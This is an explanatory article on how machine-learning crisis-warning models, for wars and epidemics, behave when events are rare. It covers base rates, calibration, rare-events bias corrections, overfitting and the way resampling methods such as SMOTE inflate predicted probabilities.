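# How machine learning warning systems behave when the crisis is almost unprecedented

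## What would it mean for a crisis-warning model to be conservative?

A crisis-warning model is a computer program that estimates how likely a dangerous event is in a given place and period, such as a civil war in a country next year or a cholera epidemic in a province next month. Governments and aid organisations can use these estimates to decide where to send diplomats, money or staff before a crisis starts. Many of the models use machine learning, which means the program derives its rule from records of past cases instead of following one that an expert wrote.

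A crisis-warning model can be conservative by giving probabilities that are too low, raising too few alarms, or underestimating the size of the disaster. Evidence of one of these is often weak evidence of the others. People often assume that models will be conservative because wars, mass killings, epidemics and record storms are rare, and a model trained almost entirely on periods without them seems likely to understate the danger and miss the next crisis.

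### From past cases to an alarm

A model that warns of civil war can use a table with one row for each country in each year (a country-year). The columns record things like income, population and recent violence, along with whether a civil war began. The base rate is the share of rows in which one did. This section borrows round numbers from Ulfelder (2011), *Making a Case for (Imperfect) Statistical Modeling*, a paper for a seminar on genocide warning, in which five of 150 countries suffer a new civil war each year. This gives a base rate of about 3 per cent, which Ulfelder thought slightly above the real figure.

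The other 97 per cent of rows record no new war. Statisticians call this class imbalance, and it also occurs outside war forecasting. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), which compares programs for sorting recorded terrorist attacks by type, counts 95 bombings for every hijacking in its test data. The programs' performance differs most on the three rarest types, which make up 1.7 per cent of the cases.

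Some researchers resample the data before training, which means they change the ratio of events to non-events by copying event rows, creating artificial ones or discarding non-events. *Catching the trigger including automated event data in interstate conflict prediction*, a study of disputes between pairs of states, discarded peaceful months until conflicts made up half of the remaining 9,736 cases.

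Only 830 of those cases were the start of a conflict. An onset is the start of a new crisis where none was under way, while incidence means that a crisis is under way, whether new or continuing. Incidence is much easier to forecast because a war under way in December will probably continue into January. Mueller and Rauh (2019), in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, identify the start of conflict in previously peaceful countries as the key problem, and Wannefors (2026) was still working on onset in *The Hard Problem of Conflict Forecasting*.

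Training, or fitting, a model means adjusting its internal numbers until its output for past rows matches what happened as closely as possible. In logistic regression, long the standard method in conflict research, the model multiplies each column by a weight and adds the results into a score. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)) then turns the score into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 50 per cent, and a score of −3.4 gives about 3 per cent, close to the base rate in Ulfelder's example.

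These probabilities can be good in two separate ways, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks countries heading for war above the rest. It is usually measured by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen event gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-event. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, war breaks out in about one in ten of the countries with a 10 per cent forecast. A related measure, the calibration slope, is below 1 when the predictions are too extreme and above 1 when they are too close to the base rate.

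Calibration is hardest to check in the tail, where probabilities are very small or outcomes are very large, because there is little data there. It can also fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, as when a model fitted to the Cold War is applied to the present.

To turn predicted probabilities into warnings, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the system raises an alarm, and the choice can be fairly arbitrary. *The Currents of Conflict* (2025), which forecasts violence in small map cells, sets the threshold so that the number of predicted conflicts roughly matches the number in the last month of the training data. After an alarm, people still have to decide whether to act on it.

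### Why a good model still gives mostly false alarms

Ulfelder supposed that a model sorts countries into high and low risk with 80 per cent accuracy in both groups, which he considered on par with the state of the art in forecasting political instability. One year's results would look like this:

| | New civil war | No new civil war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 4 | 29 | 33 |
| No alarm | 1 | 116 | 117 |
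| Total | 5 | 145 | 150 |

The war without an alarm is a miss, and the 29 alarms that no war followed are false alarms. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of events that the model flagged in advance, which here is 4 out of 5, or 80 per cent. The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that it flagged, which is 29 out of 145, or 20 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that an event followed, which is only 4 out of 33, or 12 per cent.

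The low precision comes from the base rate. Twenty per cent of a large group (145 peaceful countries) is many more than 80 per cent of a tiny one. In general,

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)),

and when the base rate is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first. Ulfelder also tried a model with 95 per cent accuracy in both groups, an achievement he did not expect to see in his lifetime. It would flag 12 countries, of which five would go to war, so false alarms would still outnumber hits.

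Real models show the same pattern. VoxEU's *Why we fail to prevent civil wars* describes a model that forecasts civil war a year ahead from newspaper topics and a marker for existing armed conflict. It catches almost 90 per cent of outbreaks at a false-positive rate of 20 per cent. Civil war breaks out in roughly 2 per cent of cases, so the formula gives a precision of about 8 per cent. According to the article, governments and multilateral agencies have very little tolerance for false alarms.

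The alarms are still useful, since in Ulfelder's example a flagged country is about 14 times as likely to go to war as an unflagged one. But the list of 33 flagged countries is too long for a decision-maker who has the resources to help only a handful, and raising the threshold to shorten it means missing more wars.

A false alarm does not prove that the estimate behind it was wrong. If a country's risk is 12 per cent, an alarm for that country will be false about seven times in eight. *The Currents of Conflict* makes a similar point about north-eastern Nigeria, where the retreat of the armed group Boko Haram in 2015 led to a run of false alarms. The paper treats the retreat as a short-term trend and argues that the long-term risk there never went away.

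### Where the assumption comes from

Although these models easily produce false alarms, some people expect them to be too cautious, partly because of how people score them. In Ulfelder's example, a "model" that predicts peace for every country every year is right 145 times out of 150. It never gives a warning, yet its accuracy is 97 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for the useful model. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the same forecast would be 99 per cent accurate. A training procedure that rewards accuracy alone can easily produce such a model.

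Early work on neural networks, which pass their inputs through layers of adjustable units, ran into this problem. Lagazio and Russett's *A Neural Network Analysis of Militarized Disputes, 1885–1992* credits two 1991 studies, by Schrodt and by Garson, with showing that the networks were "biased toward the modal value", meaning the most common outcome. The paper attributes this bias to how a network learns. After each training case, the procedure compares the network's output with the true outcome and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. When nearly all the cases are peaceful, nearly all the adjustments improve the prediction of peace, and the few disputes barely change the weights. The network's functions also compress extreme values, which further reduces the influence of unusual cases.

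Their own experiment supports this. They trained one network on data about pairs of states, in which disputes made up about 3 per cent of the cases. On new data from the Cold War period, it caught none of the 418 disputes, though its accuracy was 96.97 per cent. They trained another network on equal numbers of disputes and non-disputes, and used a sample with the natural mix to decide when to stop training. On its own test data, that network caught 262 of 318 disputes and gave 7,229 false alarms, a precision of 3.5 per cent.

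Other conflict researchers reported similar failures. Beck, King and Zeng (2000), in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict*, wrote that, to their knowledge, no legitimate statistical model using annual data had ever given an international conflict a probability above 0.50. King and Zeng went on to argue that in logistic regression a small number of events pulls the estimated probabilities down. Muchlinski, Siroky and colleagues, in *Comparing Random Forest with Logistic Regression for Predicting Class-Imbalanced Civil War Onset*, found that the commonly used models fail to predict most civil war onsets in data they were not fitted to. (They also reported that a newer method did much better, which *How Cross-Validation Can Go Wrong* disputes after re-analysing their work.)

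Apart from King and Zeng's argument, though, most of this evidence concerns alarms. A network that catches none of 418 disputes may have badly underestimated the risk, but it may also have estimated the risk quite well, because where disputes occur in 3 per cent of cases, very few pairs of states are more likely than not to have one.

### Four claims

The assumption that warning models are conservative therefore has to be split up. It could mean any of the following:

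1. The probabilities are too low on average, so that they add up to fewer crises than occur.
2. The probabilities are too low for the cases at highest risk, whatever the average.
3. The system raises too few alarms, given what misses and false alarms cost the people who use it.
4. The forecasts understate the size of the crisis.

An invented example shows how easily a model can be conservative in one of the first three senses but not in another. Suppose that ten of the 150 countries each have a true risk of 20 per cent and the other 140 each have a risk of about 2 per cent, which again makes five expected wars, and that a foreign ministry wants an alarm for each of the ten.

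| Forecast | Ten high-risk countries | Other 140 | Wars implied | Threshold | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True risk | 20% | 2.1% | 5 | 10% | 10 |
| Same figure for every country | 3.3% | 3.3% | 5 | 10% | 0 |
| Too high overall, too flat | 12% | 5% | 8.2 | 10% | 10 |
| Half the true risk | 10% | 1.1% | 2.5 | 5% | 10 |
| True risk, strict threshold | 20% | 2.1% | 5 | 50% | 0 |

The second forecast is exactly right on average but much too low for the ten countries at greatest risk. The third overstates the number of wars but still understates the risk in those ten countries. The fourth is too low everywhere, but the alarm threshold is also low, so the ministry still gets the alarms it wants. The last forecast's probabilities are perfect, but it never raises an alarm.

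Beck and his co-authors suggested how the second claim could come true in practice. Swaziland and St. Lucia have essentially no chance of fighting each other, so a small change in how democratic they are makes no visible difference. The same change might matter a great deal between Iran and Iraq. A standard model estimates a single effect for all pairs of states, which is too large for most of them and "far too small for a few". This was a conjecture, but the more flexible network they built on it picked up about 17 per cent of disputes in new data, where by their account earlier models had picked up none.

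In one real case, the claims seem to point in opposite directions. Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013), in *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, took James Fearon and David Laitin's famous model of civil war and projected it over 2000 to 2009, when 33 civil wars began. At a threshold of 0.5, the model caught two of them, both in Nigeria, and gave no false alarms, which looks very conservative. But its probabilities added up to 81 wars, and Ward and colleagues concluded that it "vastly over-predicts" onsets.

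The figure of 81 counts much of the same risk several times because it adds up cumulative probabilities across years. Each country's probability keeps growing until a war starts. Nigeria's rises from 15 per cent in 2000 to 27 per cent in 2001 and 54 per cent by 2004, the year of its first onset in the data. In 2000, before any risk had accumulated, the model implied about two wars, and three began. So even the first claim, the simplest of the four, is unclear unless one specifies which period the probability covers.

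The fourth claim needs different evidence because a yes-or-no forecast does not estimate the size of a crisis. The newspaper-based model that VoxEU describes counts a conflict as a civil war once it reaches 1,000 battle deaths, and codes a war that kills 100,000 people the same way. A system could flag the right country in the right year and still leave people preparing for a disaster a hundredth as large as the one that occurs. Ulfelder wrote that he knew from experience how hard it is to predict changes in the scale of violence against civilians, and he advised forecasters to predict instead whether killings above some modest level would begin.

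## Does having few events in the data push the estimated probabilities down?

King and Zeng (2001) made the best-known argument that rarity makes forecasts too low. In *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, they warned that logistic regression "can sharply underestimate the probability of rare events". Their running example has one row for every pair of countries in every year since the Second World War. Of the 303,814 rows, 1,042 (0.34 per cent) record a war.

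Having few events does bias the estimated probabilities downward, but this bias mostly disappears once the data contain a few dozen events. It also does not lower the average probability that an ordinary logistic regression gives for its own training data. Having few events also causes overfitting, which is a bigger problem and tends to make the highest probabilities too high.

### The poorly sampled tail

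King and Zeng explain the bias using a model with a single column, such as the level of tension between two countries, where war is more likely when tension is high. Hundreds of thousands of peaceful rows show very precisely how much tension two countries can have without fighting. But if only five rows record a war, they show much less about how little tension a war can start from. The calmest of those five cases is probably tenser than the calmest case in which war is possible, because the minimum of a sample can never be lower than the minimum of the population it comes from.

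When the data contain few wars, the level of tension that best separates war from peace in the data will be too high. The estimated probability of war will then be too low for pairs of countries just below that level.

King and Zeng offered this only as an intuition, and they also derived a rough formula. It applies to a model with one column, whose weight they held fixed, and an intercept, which is the constant that the model adds to every score. If n is the number of rows and p̄ is the mean probability of an event, then

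bias of the intercept ≈ (p̄ − 0.5) / (n × p̄ × (1 − p̄)).

When events are rare, the top of this fraction is close to −0.5, the term (1 − p̄) is close to 1, and n × p̄ is the expected number of events. The bias is therefore about −0.5 divided by the number of events. It is measured in log-odds, the scale of the model's score, where the odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability of no event. Converted into odds, it looks like this:

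| Events in the data | Bias in log-odds | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.1 | about 10% too low |
| 20 | −0.025 | 2.5% too low |
| 200 | −0.0025 | 0.25% too low |
| 1,042 | −0.0005 | 0.05% too low |

Even with five events, the bias would lower a probability of 3 per cent to about 2.7 per cent. With the 1,042 events in King and Zeng's data, it is close to zero.

The table somewhat understates the effect. King and Zeng expected larger effects in models with many weights to estimate. The formula also treats every row as independent, but a four-year war between two countries fills four rows, and a war between coalitions fills many more, so there are fewer than 1,042 separate wars. Even with only 100 independent wars, though, the odds would be just 0.5 per cent too low.

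King and Zeng's simulations produced much more alarming numbers. With 20,000 rows and an event rate of 0.15 per cent, or about 30 events, the probabilities estimated by their preferred method and by ordinary logistic regression differed by at most 1.8 percentage points over a very wide range of predictor values. This is a gap between two methods, not between logistic regression and the truth, and part of it arises because their preferred method deliberately raises the estimates, for reasons explained below.

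### The number of events matters, not their share

The formula also shows that the problem is a small number of events, not a low event rate. *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (Allison 2012), a widely read note by a statistics teacher, illustrates this with three examples. A researcher with 20 events in 1,000 cases has a problem, and so does one with 20 events in 100,000 cases. A researcher with 2,000 events in 100,000 cases does not, although the event rate is the same 2 per cent as in the first example.

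Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proved that as a data set grows and its events become rarer, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of events, not the number of rows. Another 100,000 peaceful rows therefore add very little information unless new wars are added too.

At Ulfelder's rate of five new civil wars a year, thirty years of data contain 150 onsets, and the formula implies odds that are about 0.3 per cent too low. A forecaster who studies a kind of crisis that has happened only four or five times is in a much worse position. When a reader asked Allison about a data set with two events in 214 cases, he replied, "Unfortunately, sometimes you just have to give up."

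### Why the average prediction is not too low

Standard software fits a logistic regression by maximum likelihood, finding the weights that make the recorded outcomes most probable. If the model has an intercept, its average predicted probability on the training data then exactly equals the observed event rate, which limits King and Zeng's claim.

The proof is short. For row i, let yᵢ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, let sᵢ be the model's score, and let pᵢ be the probability that the score implies. The logarithm of the likelihood is

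L = Σ [yᵢ × sᵢ − ln(1 + e^(sᵢ))].

At the best-fitting weights, a tiny change in any weight must leave L unchanged, since otherwise the fit could still improve. Consider a tiny increase in the intercept, which raises every score by the same amount. The first term in the brackets then grows at the rate yᵢ. The second grows at the rate e^(sᵢ) / (1 + e^(sᵢ)), which is just pᵢ. So at the best fit,

Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ) = 0.

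Statisticians call this a score equation. It means the predicted probabilities add up to the number of events. If the data contain 150 wars, the model's probabilities across all the rows sum to 150, however rare war is.

Every other column has a similar equation. For example, if one column marks African countries with a 1 and all others with a 0, the predicted probabilities for African countries will also add up to the number of African wars.

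Insurers care about this because their prices have to cover total claims, and they call it the balance property. Wüthrich (2026), in *The Balance Property*, points out that it follows from the fitting procedure alone, so it holds even if the model is wrong about how the data arose. But it has limits:

- It concerns only the training data. If the past happened to be unusually peaceful, or if the world has since become more violent, the forecasts will be too low on average.
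- It depends on the formula that turns scores into probabilities. Maximum likelihood guarantees it for the logistic formula but generally not for others.
- It can fail for neural networks. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (2026), a paper on forecasting insurance claims, notes that a network whose training stops early, a common precaution against overfitting, gives biased predictions. The paper rescales them so that their average matches the data.

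### How the log-odds can be too low when the average is right

The intercept can be biased downwards even though the average probability is not, because the logarithm is a curve.

Suppose 150 countries each have a true risk of war of one in 30 per year, so that five wars are expected, but by chance half of all years have three wars and the other half have seven. A model with only an intercept estimates the risk at 2 per cent after a year with three wars and 4.67 per cent after a year with seven. These estimates average 3.33 per cent, which is the true risk. In log-odds, however, they are −3.89 and −3.02, which average −3.45, while the true value is −3.37. The odds that correspond to −3.45 are about 8 per cent too low, because going from five wars to three lowers the log-odds by more than going from five to seven raises them.

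In models with more predictors, errors in the other weights also offset the error in the intercept. In King and Zeng's simulations, the intercept was too low and the other weight too high, which they attributed partly to the requirement that the predictions match the observed event rate. Kuh, Kennedy and colleagues found the same pattern with a different fitting method in *When Bayes goes bad* (2026). In samples of 400 people with a true rate of 1 per cent, the intercept fell further below its true value with each predictor they added, but the estimated overall rate barely moved.

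Kuh and colleagues looked for rare-events bias because it was an obvious possible explanation for a puzzle in real data. In a survey of 4,799 blood samples from Melbourne, 77 had tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies, and the estimated share of people with antibodies kept falling as statisticians added more variables. The decline disappeared when Kuh and colleagues removed the part of the model that allowed for errors in the antibody test. It came from an interaction between that part and the rest of the model, not from the small number of positive tests.

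Extreme scarcity can still push estimates down in one sense. If the true rate is one in 1,000 and a sample has 400 cases, about two thirds of such samples will contain no events, and a simple maximum-likelihood estimate from them will be zero. The other third will give estimates that are much too high. The average over all samples is right, but a forecaster has only one sample, and it will probably give an estimate that is too low. (A later section covers how to estimate a risk from no events.) Kuh and colleagues saw this tendency in their smallest samples. In those samples, a Bayesian method, which combines the data with a prior assumption about plausible values, gave estimates that were too high because its default assumption favoured rates well above the true one.

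### Corrections that raise the probabilities

King and Zeng proposed two corrections. The first estimates the bias in the weights and subtracts it. They report that its results are almost identical to those of an older method by the statistician David Firth, which is now much more common.

Firth's method adds a penalty to the likelihood, so that the software maximises

L + ½ ln |XᵀWX|,

where X is the table of predictors and W is a diagonal matrix containing pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) for each row. Kosmidis and Firth (2018), in *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models*, proved that the added term is largest when every probability is one half. The method therefore pulls predictions towards 50 per cent, which for rare events means upwards.

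Firth's method is popular partly because it always gives finite weights. Kosmidis and Firth illustrate this with basketball results from late 2014, when the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of their games. Maximum likelihood puts the team's strength at minus infinity, which implies that it could never win, while Firth's method gives a low but finite strength. Maximum likelihood can also give infinite weights in conflict data if no country of a certain type has had a war. This problem is common when events are very scarce. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) found ordinary logistic regression unstable in a large fraction of simulations with 100 cases and an event rate of about 1 per cent.

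King and Zeng's second correction deals with uncertainty in the weights. Suppose a country's estimated score is −3.4, which corresponds to a probability of 3.2 per cent, but the true score could equally well be −2.4 or −4.4. Those scores correspond to 8.3 and 1.2 per cent, and their average is 4.8 per cent. For rare events, averaging over the uncertainty always raises the estimate in this way. King and Zeng approximate the increase as

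(0.5 − p) × p × (1 − p) × V,

where V is the variance of the estimated score.

King and Zeng acknowledged that after the first correction, the probabilities are already too high on average, by about the amount in the formula. This is the reverse of the earlier example, because when the log-odds are right on average, the curve makes the probabilities too high. Subtracting the amount would give nearly unbiased probabilities, but King and Zeng recommended adding it in the vast majority of applications, arguing that this reduces the total error. In their simulations, adding it gave estimates that were further off on average but varied so much less from one sample to the next that their typical error was smaller.

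Puhr, Heinze and colleagues (2016), in *Firth's logistic regression with rare events*, illustrate the corrections with a table of 105 cases. The low-risk group has five events in 100 cases, and the high-risk group has one in five. In this simple case, Firth's method amounts to adding half an event and half a non-event to each group before calculating the percentages.

| Method | Low-risk group | High-risk group | Average |
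|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 5.00% | 20.00% | 5.71% |
| Firth | 5.44% | 25.00% | 6.38% |
| King and Zeng's preferred method | 5.89% | 30.00% | 7.04% |
| FLIC | 4.86% | 22.82% | 5.71% |
| FLAC | 5.16% | 16.83% | 5.71% |

The third row follows from the formula Puhr and colleagues give for that method. The observed event rate is 6 in 105, or 5.71 per cent. The average probability from Firth's method is about 12 per cent too high in relative terms, and King and Zeng's second correction exactly doubles that bias.

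The last two rows show corrections that Puhr and colleagues proposed. FLIC keeps all of Firth's weights except the intercept, which it re-estimates so that the average prediction matches the observed event rate. Firth's method is equivalent to adding artificial cases to the data. FLAC adds a column that distinguishes those cases from the real ones, then fits the model to all of them by maximum likelihood. FLIC has since spread to other uses. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026), for instance, combines it with Firth's method when a trial is too small for an ordinary fit.

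The upward bias can be large in more realistic data too. Puhr and colleagues simulated 45 situations with ten predictors and event rates between 1 and 10 per cent. In the worst situation, with 500 cases and about 25 events, the average prediction was 19.4 per cent too high with Firth's method and 38.8 per cent too high with King and Zeng's preferred method. King and Zeng's method also had close to the largest total error in almost every situation, so Puhr and colleagues could not confirm the recommendation to use it. They cautioned that the ranking of methods depends heavily on the setting, and King and Zeng's main simulations had only one predictor. Still, lower total error is a weak defence of King and Zeng's method for a warning model with ten or more predictors and few events. A conflict forecaster who applies these corrections to avoid understating the danger may well overstate it.

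### Overfitting makes the top of the list too high

With few events, a model's average predicted probability can be right even when most of its individual predictions are wrong, because the model picks up accidental patterns as well as real ones. If three of the five countries that went to war happened to have had a recent drought, the model will give drought a large weight, whether or not it matters. The predicted probabilities are then too high for countries that share many features with the past cases and too low for countries that share none, so the calibration slope falls below 1.

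Medical researchers have studied this because they often predict rare complications. In *How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model*, Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015) used data on 3,118 patients with artificial heart valves, 56 of which had failed. Their model had ten weights besides the intercept, or 5.6 events per weight, below the common rule of thumb of at least ten. Standard logistic regression had a calibration slope of 0.76 and severely overestimated the risk for the patients at greatest risk. It put one young woman's risk at 18 per cent, ten times the average. Ridge regression and the lasso, which penalise large weights, put it at 12 and 15 per cent.

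All three models ranked the patients about equally well, with an AUC of 0.80, so a forecaster who checks only the ranking would not notice the problem.

The simulations by Puhr and colleagues show how the problem shrinks as events accumulate. These are the average calibration slopes for ordinary logistic regression:

| Cases | Event rate | Expected events | Slope, weaker predictors | Slope, stronger predictors |
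|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5% | 25 | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 30 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| 500 | 10% | 50 | 0.61 | 0.87 |
| 3,000 | 2% | 60 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 150 | 0.86 | 0.97 |

Allison's point holds here as well. The slope improves with the number of events, while the event rate jumps around from row to row.

A slope of 0.43 is a serious distortion. If the average risk is 5 per cent and the errors are centred on it, a forecast of 20 per cent corresponds to a true risk of only about 9 per cent, and a forecast of 1 per cent corresponds to about 2.5 per cent. The model therefore overstates the risk in the cases it ranks highest, which contradicts the second claim in the previous section, that those probabilities are too low. But it understates the risk in the places that look safest, so a crisis that starts in one of them will come as a surprise.

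Penalties on large weights are the usual treatment, and they can make the second claim true because they pull every prediction towards the average, sometimes too far. In Puhr and colleagues' simulations, ridge regression had the smallest total error for probabilities in 44 of the 45 situations, but its average slope was 1.28 with 25 events and weak predictors. In one of their examples, it strongly underestimated the large risks. *Shrinkage invalidates the Hosmer-Lemeshow test* (2026) reports a slope of 2.43 for a model for diagnosing glaucoma and attributes it entirely to the penalty.

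The right amount of shrinkage is also hard to choose when there are few events, because the software has to estimate it from the same scarce data. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) warns that shrinkage can improve the calibration slope on average while making it more variable, so a particular model may not be better calibrated. In the simulations with 25 events and weak predictors, the slope for ridge regression had a standard deviation of 0.85, and the models ranged from greatly exaggerating the differences between high and low risk to almost erasing them.

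## Do the usual remedies for imbalance make warnings too high?

The usual remedies do make warnings too high, often by a lot, unless the forecaster corrects the probabilities afterwards. Forecasters rebalance their training data because they fear a model that never predicts a crisis. But a model trained on data in which half the cases are crises will overstate the risk when only 1 per cent of real cases are. In most tests, rebalancing also does little to improve the ranking of cases, and a lower alarm threshold catches about as many events without distorting the probabilities.

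### Four ways to rebalance

Suppose a data set has 10,000 country-months and a new conflict began in 100 of them, a base rate of 1 per cent. A forecaster who wants equal numbers of onsets and peaceful months can get them in several ways:

- Random undersampling discards peaceful months at random until only 100 remain. The model then learns from 200 rows instead of 10,000.
- Random oversampling keeps all 9,900 peaceful months and draws onsets at random, with repeats, until there are 9,900 of them too. Each onset appears about 99 times.
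- SMOTE, short for Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique, adds 9,800 invented onsets that lie between real ones.
- Class weights leave the data alone but make each onset count 99 times as much as a peaceful month when the software measures how well the model fits. In logistic regression, this has the same effect as 99 copies of each onset.

To invent a case, SMOTE picks a real onset, finds the five other onsets most similar to it, chooses one of the five at random, and places the new case somewhere on the line between the two:

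new case = first onset + λ × (second onset − first onset),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the economy shrank by 2 per cent before the first onset and 6 per cent before the second, and the countries had 40 and 80 protests, then a λ of 0.25 gives a new onset with a 3 per cent contraction and 50 protests. This works less well for yes-or-no columns. If the first country had a civilian government (coded 0) and the second a military one (coded 1), the invented country is a quarter of a military regime, unless the forecaster rounds the value or uses an adapted version of the method.

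### How far the probabilities rise

In the example, undersampling keeps every onset but only one in 99 peaceful months. This makes the odds of an onset about 99 times higher within any group of similar country-months, such as those in poor countries that recently had a coup. Because the odds rise by about the same factor in every group, undersampling inflates the probabilities but doesn't change the order of the cases, except by chance.

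A simple formula reverses this. Let q be the model's score, s the share of events in the data it learned from, and b the true base rate. The corrected probability is

p = q × (b/s) / [q × (b/s) + (1 − q) × (1 − b)/(1 − s)].

With a base rate of 1 per cent and balanced training data, b/s is 0.02 and (1 − b)/(1 − s) is 1.98. A score of 50 per cent becomes 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99), or 1 per cent. A score of 90 per cent becomes 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.198), or about 8 per cent. The table also shows results for a base rate of 3 per cent, the rate in Ulfelder's civil war example.

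| Score after balanced training | Meaning at a base rate of 1% | Meaning at a base rate of 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 3% |
| 75% | 3% | 8% |
| 90% | 8% | 22% |
| 99% | 50% | 75% |

In log-odds, the correction is the same for every case. King and Zeng subtract

ln[((1 − b)/b) × (s/(1 − s))]

from the intercept of a logistic regression and leave the other weights as they are. For balanced data and a base rate of 1 per cent this is ln 99, or 4.6. That is vastly more than the bias from having few events, which was 0.1 with five events in the data. Milder rebalancing reduces the problem but does not remove it. With four peaceful months for every onset, the uncorrected odds would still be about 25 times too high.

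### Tests on medical data

Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors often need the probability itself and not just a yes or no. Recent criticism of resampling builds largely on *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, by van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022). They simulated 24 settings with 2,500 or 5,000 cases, 3 to 24 predictors, and event rates of 1, 10 or 30 per cent. In each setting they generated 2,000 data sets and fitted logistic regressions to the original data and to undersampled, oversampled and SMOTE versions. Resampling did not raise the median AUC in any setting.

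Resampling did, however, change the probabilities a great deal. The calibration intercept is the amount one would have to add to a model's log-odds to make its predictions right on average, so a negative value means the probabilities are too high. The median intercepts were close to zero without resampling, but with it they were −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1 per cent, about what the formula predicts.

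Resampling can also worsen overfitting. With 2,500 cases and an event rate of 1 per cent, undersampling left about 25 events and 25 non-events for estimating the effects of up to 24 predictors. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent copying, also pushed the calibration slope below 1.

The same paper gives a real example, diagnosing ovarian cancer in 3,369 women with tumours, about 20 per cent of whom had a malignant one. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without resampling, but resampling moved the calibration intercept from about 0.06 to between −1.32 and −1.50. At an intercept of −1.44, the value the formula gives, a woman with a true risk of 20 per cent would get a prediction of about 51 per cent.

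At the usual threshold of 50 per cent, the ordinary logistic regression found only 31 per cent of the cancers. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues got much the same improvement from resampling as from keeping the original model and lowering its threshold to 19.2 per cent, the share of cancers in the training data. Both approaches gave a recall of roughly 70 to 75 per cent and a false-positive rate of about 25 per cent, but only the resampled models had misleading probabilities. For a doctor who wanted to refer women with a risk of 30 per cent or more, using the resampled models would have been worse than referring nobody.

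These results apply to logistic regression, but most current warning systems use more flexible models. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to several machine learning methods in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*. The uncorrected models were at least as well calibrated as the corrected ones in every scenario.

Real data gave a similar answer. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical data sets covering 605,842 patients and eight types of model. The typical AUC fell slightly, by between 0.002 and 0.01 depending on the method, and the fall for undersampling could have been chance. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, got worse with all three methods. These are the calibration intercepts for four of their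 15 models:

| Outcome and model | Event rate | Formula | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.83 | −1.71 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, boosted trees | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death in intensive care, boosted trees | 4.6% | −3.03 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |

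(Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the ones before it.)

Undersampling raised the probabilities by about as much as the formula predicts in all four cases. Copying events and SMOTE did the same for logistic regression, but sometimes had a much smaller effect on the boosted trees. This is probably because flexible models can isolate the copied or invented events in small regions, so their predictions for patients outside those regions change little.

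Resampling did not always make the probabilities too high. In data on sepsis, it made them too low, apparently because the event being predicted was survival, the common outcome there. Three of the other 42 resampled models also clearly understated the risk. Two of the 15 models gave probabilities that were far too high even before resampling, so rebalancing is not the only possible cause of inflated warnings.

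Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, also found that the damage depends on the method. Liu used five public data sets to test boosted trees and random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees grown on random parts of the data. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after the predictions are sorted into ten bins. It was 0.052 on the original data and rose to 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE, 0.064 with copying and 0.186 with undersampling. SMOTE also raised the average AUC from 0.850 to 0.867, and Liu thought this gain was usually worth the small loss of calibration.

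The worst result came from a data set with 34 events in 2,417 cases, where undersampling raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training set of about 50 cases, because a random sample of the same size did equally badly. But that sample was balanced too, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of balancing. Balancing alone could produce an error this large, because a model that learned nothing from balanced data would give every case a probability of about 50 per cent, when the true rate was 1.4 per cent.

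### Why the problem went unnoticed

In *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) counted more than 34,000 works that cite the original SMOTE paper. They also examined 71 empirical studies on SMOTE and related methods, and none measured calibration.

The most common measure in those studies was the G-mean, which is the square root of the product of recall and the share of non-events that the model leaves unflagged. It is high only when the model classifies both events and non-events accurately, but it does not measure precision. Ulfelder's hypothetical model of civil war, with 80 per cent accuracy in both groups, would have a G-mean of 0.80 even though 29 of its 33 alarms would be false.

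Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 pairs of data set and model (106 data sets, six types of model). SMOTE gave a better G-mean in 83.5 per cent of the pairs but a better AUC in only 49.7 per cent, and it worsened the Brier score in 470 pairs. With random forests and boosted trees, tuning the threshold without resampling gave a better G-mean than SMOTE. So most of SMOTE's apparent benefit comes from moving the threshold at which the model raises an alarm.

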